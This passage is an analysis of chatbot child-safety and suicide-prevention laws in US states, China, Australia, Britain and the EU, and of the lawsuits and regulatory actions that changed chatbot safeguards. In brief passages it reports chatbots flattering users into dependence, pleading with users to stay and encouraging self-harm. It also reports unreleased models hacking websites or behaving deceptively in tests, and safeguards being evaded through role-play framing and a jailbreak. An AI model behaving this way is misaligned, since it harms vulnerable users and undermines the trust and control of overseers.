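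In Oregon, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has suggested a helpline, the operator must provide an "additional intervention" based on "clinical best practices and expertise". This addresses a weakness that Nepal and colleagues found in some chatbots, which stop recommending help once a user refuses it. But nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so an operator could probably defend several approaches. Hawaii's law and SB 243 require "evidence-based methods" only for measuring suicidal thoughts.

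Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Its attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026, and they were still drafts in mid-September. Eichen and Leong, writing at that time, expected largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado and California, so companies would not have to build a separate age check for each state.

### Who can sue, and for how much

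| Law | Who can sue | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Attorney general | Penalty of $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | Penalty of $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| California, Adam's Law | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages |
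| New York, S9051B | Attorney general | Penalty of $25,000 per violation, plus damages and repayment of profits |

These penalties grow in different ways. Suppose an operator breaks each law for 30 days and affects 2,000 children once each. Article 47's penalty would be at most $450,000, however many children used the chatbot. Under Adam's Law, the maximum would be $10 million for negligence and $30 million for intentional violations. Under S9051B, it would be $50 million if each child counted as a separate violation, but only $25,000 if the faulty feature counted as one. It is unclear from the text which count applies.

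A New York court could also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Losing an expensive model trained on teenagers' chats could be worse for a company than the fine.

Under Adam's Law, a family can sue only if their child suffered actual harm from a breach of certain duties, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings or the rules on replies. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family cannot sue merely because the chatbot let their child stay on for three hours. But if a child is badly hurt, the family can sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

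### A 15-year-old talks for 70 minutes

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a general assistant in August 2027, mentions self-harm after 50 minutes, and keeps chatting until the 70th minute. The company allows teenagers and knows this user's age. Both states' new laws are in force, and California treats the assistant as a companion chatbot.

| Moment | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation begins | The assistant gives a notice that it is AI. Memory and push notifications are off by default. | The company withholds the twelve features, so the assistant cannot use personal matters from earlier sessions. |
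| 50 minutes: the teenager mentions self-harm | The assistant clearly refers the teenager to a crisis service. | The assistant must not promote or facilitate self-harm, or discourage the teenager from seeking help. S9051B does not require a referral. |
| The company finds a credible and imminent threat | The company alerts a linked parent or provides a direct connection to a crisis line. | S9051B requires no alert or connection. |
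| 60 minutes | The session ends, unless a parent has changed the limit. | No limit applies. |
| 70 minutes | The teenager should no longer be in the same session. | No limit applies. |

S9051B, the New York law that looks stricter, gives this teenager no right to a helpline number. Article 47 does, but only if the assistant counts as an AI companion. The company could argue that it doesn't, either because it is marketed for research and productivity or because it doesn't ask unprompted questions about emotions. S9051B would strengthen the second argument, because a company that obeys it will have removed those questions for minors. If Article 47 applies, the assistant must also disclose that it isn't human when the chat begins, but it wouldn't have to repeat this for three hours.

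The leading assistants usually suggest help anyway, so the gap matters more for companies that do only what the law requires.

In California, the teenager's session ends at 60 minutes, ten minutes after the teenager mentions self-harm. The law has no exception for a child in crisis, so an app that simply locked at that point could cut the teenager off in the middle of asking for help. A careful operator would keep the crisis line on the screen after the chat closes, and might put the teenager in touch with a person before then. The law also doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session can begin. If a minute is enough, the teenager could return with nearly an hour of the daily allowance left.

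### Would New York's law bar minors from useful tools?

The Business Council, which represents New York employers, opposed S9051 in a memo dated 9 May 2026, *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors*. It argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. The bill's definition covers homework tutors, reading assistants, language apps and coding tools as well as companion chatbots, and there is no exemption for education. The Business Council expected the bill to do the most harm to students from poorer families, who may use a chatbot because they can't afford a private tutor.

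Its examples show how an ordinary lesson could break the rules. A tutor that tells a student "I think you did a great job on that answer" might be expressing a personal opinion. A tool for checking on students' mental health could not open by asking how they feel. *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), a letter from the technology trade association CCIA asking the governor to veto the bill, added that the bill would rule out tutoring that adapts to each student and might push teenagers towards foreign companion apps beyond the reach of American law. CCIA wanted the rules to apply only to children under 13.

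Supporters answer that the law removes features but leaves the chatbot available. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the bill covers general assistants because more young people use them than use companion apps, and they can cause the same kinds of harm. A student may start with homework and move on to personal troubles, and by then the chatbot can seem like a trusted friend giving advice. An exemption for anything sold as a study tool would leave that conversation uncovered.

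The New York conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that supports the bill, called chatbots "powerful learning supports" that need clear boundaries, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, argued that companies unable to make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children, according to an AI-generated account of the debate, Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026).

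The Business Council was criticising an earlier version, which also banned chatbots from using "I" and "me" and let individuals sue for punitive damages. The final law does neither. The word "ban" is too strong, because a chatbot can still explain fractions, correct an essay or help debug a program without claiming to be the student's friend.

The objection to the memory clause is stronger. A good tutor remembers that a student struggled with fractions on Monday, and the text does not make clear whether that is a matter "personal to the user". A maths tutor might qualify for the exemption for research or technical assistance, but only if it cannot respond on anything else. Because each violation could cost up to $25,000, a small educational company might stop serving New York's teenagers. The attorney general could reduce that risk by publishing examples of permitted praise and memory before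 the law takes effect.

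## What do other countries require?

China's rules are the most similar to the American state laws, because its government also wrote them for chatbots that simulate a relationship. Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union have mostly extended broader laws on online content or AI to chatbots, but these laws have not covered every chatbot.

### What China changed between draft and final text

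China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for AI services that interact in a human-like way on 27 December 2025 and invited comment (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). It issued the final measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), from the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains a full Japanese translation.

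The measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction", as Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) translates it. Tools for customer service, answering questions, work, study and research are exempt as long as they don't offer that kind of interaction. The draft had no such exemption, and it covered emotional interaction of any length. The regulators made several other changes:

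| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| A user says they are about to harm themselves | A person takes over the chat, and the operator contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The operator intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Who must give a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and older people | All users |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
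| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent for all minors | Guardian's consent for under-14s |
| Two hours of continuous use | A pop-up tells the user to pause | A message tells the user to watch the time |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
| Training models on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
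| Fines in the measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Human takeover, the draft's most ambitious control, resembled the warm handoff that clinicians prefer. But every operator, including start-ups with a handful of employees, would have needed staff on duty at all hours, and the draft set no standard for training those staff.

Under the final measures, a chatbot must respond to extreme emotions by calming the user and encouraging them to seek help. If the user clearly shows that they are about to harm themselves, the operator must also provide help and promptly alert the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when a user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss, which might protect a pensioner who is being scammed.

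Unlike OpenAI's Trusted Contact, China's rule covers people who would never have set up an alert. It could also drive away people who most want to hide their troubles from their families. California makes an exception when an alert would put a child at risk of serious harm, but China's measures include no similar exception.

### Chinese rules on minors, reminders and goodbyes

Operators may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, even if the parents agree. The ban also covers other "virtual intimate relationships", but it is unclear from the text whether these include a virtual best friend.

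Operators must take effective steps to identify minors, move them into a special mode and give them a way to appeal. The measures do not specify a method of age assurance. The special mode must offer reminders of real life and limits on time, but the measures do not specify how long those limits should be. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

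Some companies have gone further. For *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, 钟 (2026) tried several companion apps after the measures took effect. Apps including EVE and MoMood asked users whether they were 18, and required those who said yes to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Companies must tell users of every age that they are talking to AI, and repeat this in a pop-up if users show signs of dependence. The two-hour reminder also applies to everyone, although the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to signs of dependence. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told 钟 that adding pop-ups and a minors' mode does not prove that a company has met its duties. Yao thinks officials should also look at whether the product's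 design encourages longer use and deeper dependence.

Two of the rules do concern design. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must stop, and the operator may not prolong the conversation. This forbids chatbots from pleading with users to stay, which researchers have found companion apps doing. The measures also ban pandering to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A Chinese official would therefore have to link the flattery to these effects, whereas New York's ban on flattering minors doesn't require such a link.

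### Who checks Chinese companion apps

In China, an operator must assess the safety of its own service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion service or adds companion features, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report must cover how the operator identifies and helps users in extreme distress, along with users' ages, the time they spend on the service and their complaints. Provincial officials review the reports on paper every year. If an operator has skipped its assessment, they can order a new one and inspect the company.

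App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. This gives officials a way to keep a dangerous app off most phones. But the measures set no pass mark, so an operator could file a complete report on a detector that misses half the people at risk.

For most violations, officials begin with a warning and an order to fix the problem, and they can stop the operator from registering new users. If the operator refuses or the case is serious, they must order it to stop providing the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily pay these fines, so an order to stop providing the service would hurt it more.

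The same measures forbid content that incites subversion of the state or goes against "socialist core values", and require operators to train models on data consistent with those values. The same regulator therefore oversees both an operator's suicide safeguards and its political censorship.

Even before taking effect, the measures led some companies to change their products. ByteDance announced that Doubao, its general assistant and the most popular chatbot in China, would close its feature for creating custom personas on 15 July, and pointed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent announced similar closures for Qwen and Yuanbao.

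The exemption for ordinary assistants probably encouraged this split, since an assistant without personas can more plausibly be called a work tool. People will still confide in the assistant. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, reported by 钟, nearly half turned to AI when something was troubling them. If an assistant counts as a work tool, these measures do not require its operator to alert anyone when a child mentions suicide.

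### Australia lets operators block content or check ages

Australian industry groups drafted six codes on material unsuitable for children, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered them, which made them legally enforceable. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* lists generative AI services, companion chatbots, app stores, games and pornography websites among the services the codes cover. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026. They apply to ChatGPT as well as companion apps, according to LatestLY's *Australia AI Crackdown*.

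Australia's codes cover pornography, severe violence, and content about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The operator of a companion chatbot must either stop it from producing sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate content for anyone, or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from that content. eSafety explains that the operator must also provide crisis and mental health information. Adam's Law in California gives operators a similar choice, but an operator that avoids age checks there must also apply children's time limits to adults. Australia doesn't require this of operators that block the content.

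Before the codes began, the regulator used another power to find out what companion apps were doing. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, which faced fines of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer, according to eSafety. CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* (2026) reports that most of them relied on users to state their own age, and that many lacked effective protection against sexually explicit content.

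The questions may have had some effect by themselves. Character.AI told the regulator that it had made or planned improvements, including age assurance, restrictions on open-ended chat and software that analyses the sentiment of messages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026). But the company was also facing lawsuits in the United States, and it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors worldwide, so the changes can't be attributed to Australia alone.

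The regulator monitors compliance and has promised to act where failures are "systemic" (eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet*, 2026), so a single bad reply is unlikely to bring a penalty. The regulator can first direct a company to comply, and a company that breaches the direction faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. LatestLY reports that the regulator is also prepared to act against "gatekeepers", such as app stores and search engines, that give access to services without age checks.

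eSafety (2026) announced an early direction under the codes two months after they began. It was aimed at a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, and the regulator stressed that it would be firm with high-risk services unwilling to cooperate. A service like this is a fairly simple target, because producing the forbidden images is its whole purpose. It will be harder to prove that a companion chatbot systematically gives suicidal teenagers poor information, especially as clinicians disagree about what a good reply is.

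### The British gap for standalone chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on search services and on "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what other users post. Parliament wrote it mainly with social media in mind, and whether it covers a chatbot depends on the product's features. A companion app that lets users publish characters for others to talk to can count as a user-to-user service, and a chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service. Operators of these services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. They must also protect children from some legal content, including material that encourages suicide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

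A chatbot that talks privately with one user and does neither of these things may fall outside the Act. In February 2026, Ofcom continued investigating the social network X over images made with Grok but decided not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains that the decisions differed because of the Act's definitions, so two services built on the same model had different legal duties.

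On 16 February the government promised to close the gap quickly (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons, it planned to create a power to make chatbots outside the Act "protect their users from illegal content". Lauro Fava, a lawyer at the firm, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would further complicate a law he already considers too prescriptive.

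On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), RPC expected the government to oppose this because ministers preferred to extend Ofcom's regulation.

Two Acts became law on 29 April 2026. One of them, the Crime and Policing Act, allows ministers to make regulations that reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. Law firms describe its criminal provisions differently. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports a new offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke (2026) describes narrower offences, aimed at tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The narrower account fits better with the government's opposition to the Lords' proposal.

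The UK's Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act gives ministers a power to restrict children's access to particular chatbot functions, and required a first statement on progress by 29 July, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Grants Fast-Track Powers to Restrict Children's AI Chatbot Access* (2026). The power could cover harms that a rule limited to illegal content could not, such as a companion chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it.

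Neither Act specifies which safeguards the operator of a standalone chatbot must build. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) expects ministers to use their new powers to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, without another Act of Parliament. Until those regulations take effect, a private companion app with no search and no shared characters has no duty in Britain under the Online Safety Act to detect suicidal users or check users' ages.

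### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI products generally, and three parts of it matter most for chatbots.

The first is a ban on harmful manipulation. A company may not offer or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is arguably manipulative, but keeping someone online for another ten minutes is unlikely to count as significant harm. If the same tactics led a lonely teenager to stop eating or sleeping, a regulator would have a much stronger case. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide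 turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Unlike New York, the EU does not require the operator to repeat it every three hours. National authorities check most AI products, although the EU's AI Office now has a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

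Finally, the Act regulates the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office supervises these developers, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

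These duties apply wherever the model is used, including in other companies' apps. But they address large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and don't require the model to ever suggest a helpline.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the digital omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it took effect. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, but left the chatbot notice on schedule, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. The timetable is now:

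| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two bans added by the omnibus; duty to mark AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August |
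| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay makes little difference to most chatbots because the Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use. It does list emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A crisis detector that analyses a user's voice might therefore face the high-risk rules in December 2027, but one that analyses only text would not.

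### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, may affect ChatGPT's safeguards more than the AI Act does. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot in this category (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

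OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties. *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) notes that these include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Under the Digital Services Act, such risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so an assessment of ChatGPT should cover emotional dependence and replies to suicidal users. Independent auditors must check the company's compliance every year. The Commission supervises the process and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

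The law lets OpenAI choose which controls to build. The company might propose better age prediction or a stricter crisis protocol, and the Commission could then dispute whether that was enough. This allows the safeguards to change as evidence improves, but nobody can know in advance exactly what compliance requires. Most companion apps have far fewer than 45 million European users, so the strictest rules do not apply to some of the chatbots that did worst in safety tests.

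### How these rules differ from American state laws

Laws differ on what a companion app's operator must do when a 30-year-old user says they are about to kill themselves. In China, the operator must intervene and alert the person's emergency contact. New York and California require a referral to a crisis service, but the operator doesn't have to tell anyone the user knows. Australia's codes require crisis information. The EU's AI Act has no specific duty for this situation. In Britain, the operator's duties depend on whether the app has search or shared content.

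China also makes app stores check companion apps' safety assessments, and it explicitly bans virtual partners for all minors. New York's ban on implying a personal relationship may have a similar effect. The EU requires the largest services to look for harm across their whole user base, including adults, while the US state companion laws mostly regulate individual conversations.

American states are stricter about time and memory. California's default settings for children restrict both, while China requires only that time limits be available in the minors' mode, and users can continue after its two-hour message. California also lets the family of a harmed child sue under the chatbot law itself, whereas officials enforce China's measures and Australia's codes.

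辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared China's draft with the first New York and California laws and argued that American law lets adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. That was a fair description of the 2025 state laws, but it no longer fits the rules for American children, since both states now regulate flattery and claims of human feeling.

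The two countries also treat general assistants differently. A Chinese company can escape the companion rules by removing personas from its assistant and avoiding sustained emotional interaction, while New York's second law covers general assistants with or without personas.

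## How have existing laws and lawsuits changed chatbots?

Companies added many of today's output controls before any chatbot law required them. By then, privacy regulators, consumer-protection officials and bereaved families were already using older laws against them. None of those laws mentions a crisis protocol or an age check, but each gives someone a way to put pressure on an operator:

| Power | Who can use it | What it can do |
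|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Make a company answer questions and hand over documents |
| Data-protection order | European privacy authorities | Stop a company using people's data, which can close the service; impose fines |
| Consumer-protection suit | The FTC and state attorneys general | Win penalties and court-ordered changes if a company misled people or harmed them unfairly |
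| Product liability or negligence suit | Injured users and their families | Win compensation |
| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Stop a company supplying a model to people abroad |

### Italy's orders to Replika and ChatGPT

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to use such data. A contract with the user can provide one, but the authority pointed out that children in Italy cannot make a valid contract of this kind. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, so it could not tell which of them were children. The regulation contains little about chatbots, but it had in effect required age assurance.

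Within days, Replika's characters also stopped taking part in erotic role-play, even with paying adults. Many users were distraught, and in March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the removal had nothing to do with Italy's order, so the timing is the only link between the two.

The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Luka had added checks after the 2023 order, but the authority found them still deficient two years later.

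At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April with a question about users' age, clearer privacy notices and a form people could use to keep their data out of training. OpenAI presented these changes as its response to the authority.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

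Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breaches of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

To win a negligence claim, a family must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A strict product liability claim is easier for the family to prove, because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But strict product liability applies only if the chatbot legally counts as a product.

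In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not yet prepared to treat its replies as protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, highlighted the judge's refusal to dismiss the founders from the case. Conway also kept Google in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. Anyone who finances or supports a risky chatbot therefore has some reason to ask about its safeguards.

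In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Mills counts five settled cases. The parties did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Character.AI promised any new controls.

Character.AI had already made changes while the lawsuit was under way. On the day Garcia sued, the company described its helpline pop-up, a notice after an hour of use, and changes meant to show minors less sensitive content. It said it had been investing in safety for the previous six months, so some of this work probably began before the suit.

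The evidence is better for why Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat a year later. When it announced the ban, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers encounter when they talk to AI. The FTC had sent it a formal list of such questions the month before, and more families had sued. The company did not say how much each of these influenced its decision.

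### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claimed strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have protected their son with technology it already had. They say its monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm, but the flags triggered no action. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI automatically blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If a court accepts these claims, OpenAI had a classifier that detected self-harm but had not connected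 it to an action.

OpenAI published its post about ChatGPT's crisis safeguards on the day the Raines sued. The post mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the family. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. The company has never said that the lawsuit caused either step, but the timing strongly suggests that it had some influence.

In its formal answer that November, OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had evaded the safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character. It also said that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

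That last point could help either side, because it suggests both that ChatGPT often detected the danger and that the company let a conversation continue after its main safeguard had failed dozens of times.

On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered the Raine case and about a dozen others to proceed together. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design decision, and that a bad design decision is a defect. This dispute is still central to the litigation fifteen months after the Raines sued.

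Controls aimed at minors would not have covered many of the people in these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five early wrongful death claims involving people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

One of the newest cases also raises doubts about OpenAI's improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI updated how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide. His father alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. No court has tested these claims yet.

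OpenAI also faces suits over violence against other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. It has already failed to stop a federal suit by the family of a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

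### What the Federal Trade Commission has asked

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after launch, enforce their age limits, approve characters and make money from people's engagement.

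An order of this kind does not require a company to change its product, but it may still lead to more safety testing, because a company that has to describe its tests has a reason to run some. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

Thirteen months later, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, which are a step closer to a lawsuit, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so they may have little to do with teenagers or suicide.

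The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A deceptive practice misleads consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company accused of deception could simply stop calling its chatbot safe, but one accused of unfairness may have to change the chatbot.

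### Suits by state attorneys general

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the week that the settlements with families became public. The state alleges that the company advertised Character.AI as safe for young people, although its characters manipulated them and sent them sexual messages and content about self-harm. It also accuses the company of gathering children's data without asking their parents, and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). In October the state added allegations that characters had advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026).

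Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share long identical passages. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other users by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company built up users' dependence to increase engagement. They also accuse it of using children's data without getting proper consent or taking adequate steps to find out which users were children.

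*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models. The pause would have little to do with how ChatGPT responds to a teenager in distress.

OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers, parental controls and break reminders. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures describe typical users, but the suits concern the much smaller number who came to harm. OpenAI has a better point when it asks for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry", because a judgment against one company binds only that company.

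The states might obtain terms like those in Meta's social media settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### What happens to controls when a company fails

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its data must deal with child safety and privacy. They noted that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, and that a buyer could lift those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

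California's and New York's new laws will bind any buyer of Character.AI that serves minors in those states. Elsewhere, the company's restrictions, its best-known response to public pressure, might last only until it is sold. The states could ask for the restrictions as a condition of sale, but Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that their filing only reserves the right to object.

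### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or with even less clothing. Authorities already had laws against this. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom opened an investigation of X under Britain's Online Safety Act on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

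On 9 January, X limited image requests to Grok on its network to paying subscribers, which mostly made abusers easier to identify. On 14 January, it said Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, so at least that control depends directly on the law.

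Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In early February, Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce sexualised images of people after telling it that the people shown had not consented. xAI had acted fastest on the pictures that appeared publicly on X, where regulators could see them.

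### The withdrawal of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, concerned about a jailbreak, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and a chatbot on the open internet has users around the world.

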